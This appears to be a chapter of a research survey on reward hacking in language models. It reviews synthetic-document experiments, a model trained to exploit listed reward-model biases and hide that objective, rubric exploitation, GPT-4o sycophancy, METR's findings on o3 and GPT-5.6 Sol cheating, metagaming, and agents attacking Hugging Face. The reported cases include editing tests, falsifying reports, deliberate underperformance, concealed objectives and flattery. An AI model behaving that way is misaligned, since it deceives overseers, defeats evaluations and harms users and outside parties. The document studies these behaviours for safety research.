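Most of these reference scores come from other models. This is harmless in the gold-model experiments if the question is only how a proxy diverges from its source, but Gao and colleagues point out that people's recorded choices can also diverge from what they really want, which their set-up leaves out. Two CHERRL researchers scored answers from 24 points in training by hand and differed from the clean judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to detect a bonus of 0.5 but not a subtle loss of quality.

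The check on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel has a different weakness, because the human experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than by the trained policies. Optimisation moves a policy towards unusual answers, and the panel could be less reliable on these than on the answers used to test it. Lyu and colleagues have the most reliable reference, a program that compares the final number with the correct one, but this works only where there is a single right answer.

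The experiments also differ in how well they show the frequency of gaming in ordinary training. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges as developers might really use them, so their exploitation rates describe naturally occurring flaws, though for one family of policies and with a single run of each configuration. The planted bonus in CHERRL and the planted tricks in Lyu and colleagues' runs make the process visible and help researchers separate cause from coincidence, but they cannot show how often ordinary training would go wrong. The unseeded control runs illustrate this limit, since a judge with glaring faults did no visible harm in 300 steps to a policy that hardly ever triggered them. A longer run or a policy with different behavior could have ended differently.

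All the policies had between 1.2 and 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. Size made little difference to over-optimisation within that range, but much more capable models might be able to find a judge's flaws without relying on chance. Even the small models' training text may have included material about AI judges, so "not told" means only that the prompt did not describe the reward.

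The two CHERRL settings without hacking may be cases where the policy seldom discovers the bonus by trial and error. Qwen3-4B could add a warm closing almost every time it was asked to, but such closings did not become dominant during the VerInstruct run that rewarded them. One sentence in the prompt might have been enough to make them dominant.

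## Experiments that tell the model what the reward favours

Experimenters can tell a model what its reward favours in the prompt, or they can train the model on text that contains this information so that it can recall it later. The second method is closer to what happens when a model's training text includes papers or forum posts about how developers score answers.

Researchers study this with synthetic-document training, which starts from a short description of an imaginary world in which, for example, reward models give recipes extra credit for containing chocolate. A language model expands the description into thousands of news articles, academic papers and internal memos written as if the claim were true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in ordinary pretraining, and give it tasks whose prompts don't mention the claim. If it starts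 putting chocolate in recipes, it is probably using what it learned from the documents.

The content of the documents matters a great deal, because an article about AI models that add chocolate to every recipe gives the model behaviour to imitate. If an article reports only how the scoring works, the model has no such example and must determine its own response.

### Documents about reward hacking

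An early experiment, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025), mixed the two kinds of content. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude, the family of models their company, Anthropic, develops. In the "pro" set, Claude wants to maximise its reward above all, always hacks when it can, and trains in environments that are easy to hack. In the "anti" set, Claude wants to do what users intend, never hacks, and trains in secure environments. Neither set contained an example of a hack. Both used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone cannot explain differences between the results.

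The researchers tested the models on office-style tasks with slightly leading requests, such as a request for a highly persuasive phone review emphasising the phone's strengths. A model could hack this task by exaggerating the phone's features and ignoring reported faults. Each model reasoned in a scratchpad after being told that no overseer would read the scratchpad. A second model judged whether the answer was a hack and whether the scratchpad contained reasoning about how to maximise reward. The table gives the results for the largest model in an internal series and for a version of Haiku, a smaller Claude model.

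| Model | Measure | No documents | Pro set | Anti set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two other models in the series did not fit the pattern. The pro set did not increase hacking in one of the larger models, and the researchers could not explain why. The anti set did not reduce hacking in the smallest model, whose answers often strayed from the task. Many of the criteria for a hack were vague, such as whether an answer used pretentious language, so some of the counted hacks may have been ordinary bad writing.

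The anti set made the largest model think about reward more often but hack less. Some of those documents claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, and a model that believes this can pursue reward and still behave well. A model's beliefs about the criteria may therefore affect hacking more than whether it thinks about them.

Another test disclosed a grading flaw to every model. The prompt contained a simple programming problem and the code that would grade the answer. A model could overwrite the grading function so that any answer passed, and comments in the code described this flaw. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model without documents then tried to overwrite the function in 0.02% of cases, the anti model in 0.01% and the pro model in 0.09%. Only the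 pro model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Disclosing the flaw therefore produced almost no gaming by itself in these models. The pro documents raised the rate without describing this flaw, so they seem to have made the model more likely to exploit information already in the prompt.

Hu and colleagues then gave the models more realistic training, either on example conversations or with reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite the grading function, the most harmful effect, fell to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. Small increases in hacking remained on the office-style tasks, though some may have been due to chance. The documents' influence tended to survive reinforcement learning better than training on examples. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so an existing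 habit can carry over.

A further experiment started with models that had learned from examples to be helpful and now rarely reasoned about reward. These models then trained with a grader that accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. All of them began to hack more, and those that had earlier read the pro documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents' influence can apparently return when training rewards it, even after it seems to have gone.

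These effects appeared after the models were trained, at the end of pretraining, on three passes through the pro set, which contained about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A real training set would contain far fewer such documents, scattered among other text. The researchers called the work preliminary and saw no immediate safety concern for the models of the time.

### A model that learned to exploit listed biases

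Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and released the resulting model.

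They first trained Llama on the documents from the original exercise, which describe 52 supposed biases of reward models and refer to an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, prefer Python variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid, and penalise health answers that encourage the user to see a doctor.

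The second stage taught the model to act on this knowledge. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six answers. Four came from a version of the prompt that told the model to maximise its reward model score, and they began its hidden planning with a sentence about exploiting the biases in the Oxford study. The other two came without this help. A classifier then listed the biases that could apply to each answer and those that the answer actually used, and

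reward = number of biases that both applied and appeared in the answer

An answer with a recipe and a few figures might be able to exploit three biases. If it exploited two, it scored 2, however bad the recipe was. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring and trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

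The researchers held five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which the classifier found that one of the five applied or appeared. The model had read about these biases but received no reward for using them. The researchers then tested the model with 100 generated prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for each of five others. Each prompt gave the model an obvious chance to use the bias where it would be out of place, such as a request for a classic French onion soup.

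DPO increased the model's use of both groups of biases. The increase in the held-out group matters most because the model had to combine a learned habit with facts it had read elsewhere. Finding and removing the rewards for some known biases might therefore not stop the model from exploiting others, if it has read about them and has learned to exploit biases in general.

When the researchers instead used plain fine-tuning, training the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it used the practised biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that an imperfect filter was the cause. Suppose the chocolate bias is one of the five held-out biases and a recipe without chocolate gets past the filter. A model that imitates this recipe learns to leave chocolate out. In DPO, the other answer in the pair probably has no chocolate either, so the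 model learns nothing about chocolate from the comparison, only that answers with more of the other biases are better. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the contrast with DPO shows that two models with the same knowledge can use it very differently.

The researchers also found a possible sign that the model connected the biases with one another. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active both when the model read the documents about biases and when it recommended films, encouraged people to vote or wrote unnecessary decimal places. The same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text in the original Llama, so it is not specific to rewarded behaviour.

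The final stage of training taught the model to hide its objective. Before that, an automated interviewer could get it to explain that reward models had shaped its odd habits. Afterwards, it almost never admitted this, even when the interviewer knew the objective, but it kept using the biases. A developer who asks a model whether it is exploiting known criteria may therefore learn little from the answer.

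Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that were introduced to the model only in its prompt. They showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points, and then asked it about an unrelated article. In control versions, the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone with no role in training, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. If the model used bullet points equally often in both versions, it would only be repeating an idea from the text. In a Haiku model with the same kind of hidden objective, the difference between the two versions grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama, it grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped.

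The training reward in these experiments counted the biases on the list, and some of the training answers came from prompts that told the model to exploit them. The study therefore shows that developers can teach a model to look up what the reward favours and do it, but not that a model would start doing this merely because it knew the biases. Testing that would require rewarding the model for something else, such as ordinary helpfulness, and checking whether it used the biases anyway.

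### Opposite beliefs about the grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, designed an experiment in which the documents describe only what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used it to study how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, a dependence they call reward-seeking. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains how this differs from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without any idea that there is a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

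In their first attempts, they trained models to please one party, then told them what a different party preferred. These attempts failed because a model could assume that the first party shared the preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that reads about a grader's preference may follow it because it assumes users want the same thing.

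The researchers therefore gave each model two conflicting preferences. One copy read that the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. If p₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions and p₂ is the second copy's share, the gap is

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

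A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The logarithms give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4, while one from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints was the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on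 some of the other tasks.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

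| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same contrast between the checkpoints.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards dishonesty, but it had done so about as often before it read any documents. The documents saying that the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect, cutting the rate to 9%. In this experiment, knowledge of the criteria mostly reduced misconduct, because the stated criteria were good ones. It did not make the model trustworthy, however, because the copy that kept its promises had also read that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task, so it too may have been following the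 grader over its developer.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the documents said about the grader. They could still measure the grader's influence because both sets contained a similar amount of text about honesty.

The method worked on most models whose preferences the researchers already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers had to revise their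 documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. If a new model showed no gap, they could not tell whether it ignored the grader or had failed to recall the documents.

### After training that rewards hacks

The increase across the o3 checkpoints comes from a single run, but Højmark and colleagues found a similar increase in gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave the original models and Redwood's versions the documents about list comprehensions. The difference between the two copies, averaged over three pairings with the grader, rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for Redwood's version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test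 files, so the models had learned something broader than editing them.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes models that were given knowledge of hacks and then trained in real coding environments where hacking was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that rewarding unintended behaviour can make a model misbehave in situations unlike those in training. They add that inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour counts as intended, can partly prevent this. Because the models were rewarded for hacking as well as given knowledge of hacks, the result does not show that the knowledge alone would have caused the wider misconduct.

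### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues trained models on millions of words about what the reward favours, but they also tried putting this information in the prompt, which sometimes worked very well. In one test, a user asked the late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray line of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

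For a systematic comparison, the researchers put the conflicting preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership in the prompts of short Python tasks. The models often did the programming with little reasoning about the preferences, so the researchers had to add a request to reason explicitly about each party's wishes. A disclosed criterion may therefore have little effect if the model treats it as background, so one sentence may not always be enough to bring out a rare behaviour such as the warm closings in CHERRL.

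With the added request, both o3 checkpoints followed the grader's preferences. When the preferences appeared in the user's message and the grader's conflicted with the users', swapping them changed the late checkpoint's style by 69 percentage points and the early one's by 56. When the grader's conflicted with leadership's, the two checkpoints changed by almost the same amount. When the preferences appeared in the system's or developer's instructions instead, swapping them changed the early checkpoint's style more. Prompts therefore revealed reward-seeking, but not the increase from the early to the late checkpoint that the documents had revealed.

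The researchers' main explanation is that capable models suspect they are being tested. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the stated preference might be a trap to see whether they would put the grader first, and then chose the other style. A version of GPT-5.5, which had undergone safety training unlike the checkpoints, was especially sensitive to signs of a test. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over the leadership. Adding a short prefix that made the prompt look like a test changed these gaps to −5 and −9. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have reduced its gaps regardless of its attitude to graders.

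The models' suspicion may also have been a form of reward-seeking, directed at the people running the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. Such behaviour looks the same as loyalty to users.

### Showing the model its rubric

A model shown a rubric learns much more about what the reward favours than a model told about a preference concerning quotation marks. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a capable model can do with a rubric. They wrote 169 tasks that each demand a firm conclusion from a small set of documents that doesn't support one, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Another model wrote a rubric for each task without knowing that the task was impossible. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible, whether or not it was honest. The rubric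 counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and made a claim from a separate list of claims that the documents could not support.

One task asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents included no prevention trials. One rubric item gave full marks for the answer 0.0%, as if no trials meant no chance of a benefit. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer saying that the documents provided no such probability scored 36.

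Across 150 of the tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On a subset of 45 tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics for them had failed, the lowest rate was 36%. The rate was zero with rubrics written to match the list of unsupported claims. So disclosure was harmless when the rubric was sound, at least against this attacker.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked for unsupported claims. With Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 15 rubrics counted as exploited, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

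The main comparison does not measure how much the attacker gained from seeing the rubric. The questions push a model towards a decisive answer, so one that had never seen a rubric would probably make some of the same unsupported claims. The attacker was also told to maximise the score, whereas a model trying to help a user might use the rubric to check that it has covered everything.

*Writer-R1* (2026) compares training a small model on creative and practical writing with and without rubrics. In the stage that trains on examples, rubrics built in several steps raised the model's score on a writing benchmark by 0.091, and rubrics written in a single step lowered it by 0.006. The comparison measures writing quality, not gaming, and every version that went on to reinforcement learning had rubrics.

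No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cleanly compare a policy trained with its rubric in view to an otherwise identical policy trained without it, checking both against a reference score. The CHERRL environment would suit such a test because its planted preference is known exactly. In one run, researchers could add a sentence to each prompt saying that the grader likes warm closings. In a second, the sentence could attribute that preference to someone with no influence on the score, and a third run could omit it. They could compare when hacking begins and how far the clean score falls, then remove the sentence to see whether the warm closings remain.

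### What the knowledge changes

Knowledge of the criteria could increase gaming by shortening the policy's search for tricks, especially those that are hard to discover, without changing what the model is trying to do. But this cannot explain the results with the o3 checkpoints. Those models received no reward after reading the documents, so there was no search to shorten, and the late one still behaved very differently depending on what it had read. It also cannot explain the test with the grading function, because the prompt described the flaw to every model, including those that almost never used it.

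A second possibility is that reading about rewards gives a model a new goal. The increase in reasoning about reward after the pro documents fits this, as does its return when Hu and colleagues later rewarded hacking. The o3 results point the other way, because the early and late checkpoints were given the same documents and the late one responded far more strongly. The tendency to follow the grader therefore seems to have come mainly from the reinforcement learning between the two checkpoints. The documents then supplied information about which behaviour would satisfy the grader. Llama's two versions suggest something similar. Both were given the same articles about biases, but only the version trained on preferences made more use of the biases it had never practised.

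The experiments may also have suggested the behaviour to the models. This is a serious problem for the pro documents, which repeatedly told a Claude model that Claude always hacks. A model that hacks after reading them may be acting out the description rather than seeking reward. It is a smaller problem for Højmark and colleagues, whose documents left out how AI models behave and mentioned both coding styles to both copies. One party's documents could still have been more persuasive than another's, but that would have affected the early checkpoint as well as the late one. Suggestion also doesn't easily explain the 11-point change in the Haiku model, because the control articles mentioned the same kinds of preference but attributed them to others.

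The effects of suggestion and of a model's goals can be difficult to separate, even in principle. A model that has read many accounts of AI systems hacking their rewards may come to expect that behaviour of itself, and then receive rewards for it in training. The search time saved by disclosure is easier to measure, because hacking should start earlier in a run with disclosure, but none of these experiments compared when hacking started with and without it.

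## Gaming observed in deployed AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. Nobody had planted a flaw in its reward or trained it on documents about graders, so cases like this show what happens in ordinary development. But their causes are harder to isolate than in an experiment, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models.

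### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honesty).

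Changing the weights of reward signals can favor flattery even if every signal works as before. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 10% of the reward, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If feedback makes up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights.

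The updated model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

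That trial gave a poor reference score because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win users' approval would do well on both. The expert testers' judgments were closer to an independent check, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to override them.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

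OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report a training run that left out only the feedback signal. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the thumbs data contributed.

### A reward for goblins

A later case is less serious but better documented. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Answers in this style made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared almost 80 times as often per response as in other styles.

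OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but mentions of goblins also rose without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to later training on some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins.

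Mentioning goblins raised the score without making answers better, so this counts as gaming. There is no evidence that the model had information about what the reward favoured. The policy learned to mention goblins much as the Sudoku policy learned to use the digit 7. OpenAI first measured the habit in November but found the cause only after it had started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit.

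### What METR saw in o3

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, has found gaming that looks more deliberate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and switched off the step that made the timing accurate. In another, o3 changed the test for equality so that any answer counted as a match.

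An early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of METR's tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run.

METR suggests that disclosing the scoring function may explain part of the difference. On RE-Bench tasks the model could read the whole function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeing the criteria. Knowing about a flaw is not enough to make a model exploit it, because the Haiku models in Hu and colleagues' experiment almost never used a grading flaw that their prompt described.

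After o3 proposed the graphics-processor trick, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks matched what users wanted.

Instructing the model not to hack made little difference. METR added different sentences to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Each run accounts for five percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

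People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way as the AI systems. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. METR searched one set of runs by another model by checking unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The score check found three hacks and the language model found four, with two in common. If the methods miss hacks independently, a standard estimate from this overlap is 3 × 4 / 2, or six hacks, one more than the five that METR found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are tiny and the misses are probably not independent, since a subtle hack is hard to spot by any method.

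### The effect of reasoning training

METR's tests do not show where the behaviour came from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed their tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%.

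The evaluation used eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model acted as a customer service agent and could choose which customers to invite to rate it. Leaving out the rating link more often with angry customers than with friendly ones counted as gaming. In another, the model had to summarise a set of articles, one of which was missing. It could pass by inventing a summary, because the check described in the prompt looked only for an answer in the right format. Training raised the rate of gaming by an average of 43% outside coding and 301% in coding, where the developers had concentrated much of their training.

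In one setting, the model received a multiple-choice question and an explicit statement that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This setting was among the three with the most gaming on average. However, it had no matching version without the statement, and some models may have read the statement as an instruction about which answer to give.

The researchers also warn that models were sometimes too weak to complete a hack before reasoning training, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. In two of the studies he reviews, they generally do, with exceptions for one company's models in each, while a third study finds the opposite.

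### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

By June 2026, gaming had become common enough to make one of the best-known measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon, unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026), METR usually gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and counts any success that breaks the rules as a failure.

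METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

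| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates diverge because they treat successful cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats successfully five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the five cheating runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. The 30% rate implies a horizon below 16 hours, and the other two rates imply a horizon above it. If the model cheated all ten times, leaving out those runs would remove all evidence about the task. This happened with several of Sol's longest and most informative tasks.

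The standard method probably understates a cheating model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR had access to Sol's private reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published summary. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document on testing that accompanies a model's release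 (quoted in R&D World, 2026).

Gaming also affects ordinary users. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found high rates of models exaggerating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case.

### Reasoning about graders

Some models write about a grader while they work, even when nobody has mentioned one. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls the broader pattern metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The definition includes reasoning that is mistaken or doesn't lead to misbehavior. In one example, a model told not to use code considered using it anyway, reasoned that someone could inspect its actions, and complied.

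The researchers followed a version of o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, though metagaming in general increased there too. The increase also appeared where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model was not simply writing more.

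In one scenario, the prompt included a rule that a score above a threshold would prevent the model's deployment, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. The model reasoned about the evaluation much more often as training progressed. This increase did not occur when the rule instead prevented deployment for scores below the threshold, so the increase depended on the model's incentive to score badly.

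Later safety training had uneven effects. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the scenario about deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that the large drop in metagaming is hard to interpret. The model may have come to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

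Anthropic has looked for such unwritten thoughts in its own models, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the findings from its system cards. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

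Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that were not, and that the distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. This is better evidence that the representation affects the model's behaviour than written reasoning would be, provided that suppressing an unrelated representation would have a smaller effect.

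The system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Outsiders have questioned how far such findings can be trusted. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) praises the earlier card's candour but argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model detected that it was being tested. It adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

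The published rates cannot be ranked against one another, because they count different things in different places.

| Behaviour | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking by an early o3 | METR's HCAST runs | 0.7% |
| Written reasoning about the grader by two o3 checkpoints | Tests designed to elicit it | 30–32% |
| Actions aimed at the grader by the same checkpoints | The same tests | 39–42% |
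| Unwritten signs of grader awareness in Opus 4.8 | Sampled training episodes | About 5% |
| Metagaming in ChatGPT | Single answers to users | About 0.03% |
| Metagaming in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Internal conversations | About 0.01% |

On the tests Højmark and colleagues used, the checkpoints acted on the grader more often than they wrote about it, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss some cases. The two figures for deployed products are low, but they include only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, and ordinary questions seldom resemble the tasks developers train models on most heavily.

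### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

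Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon had a way to produce answers that would pass, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They put great effort into satisfying this criterion. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

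Publication therefore gave the agents a mistaken idea of the criteria, which seems to have led to more misconduct. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, applicants who act on a wrong guess about a secret rule harm themselves and the scorer, whereas here the damage fell on an outside company. Fuller disclosure would not necessarily have been safe. Agents who knew that the check was missing might have left Hugging Face alone, but they could also have submitted their false answers at once.

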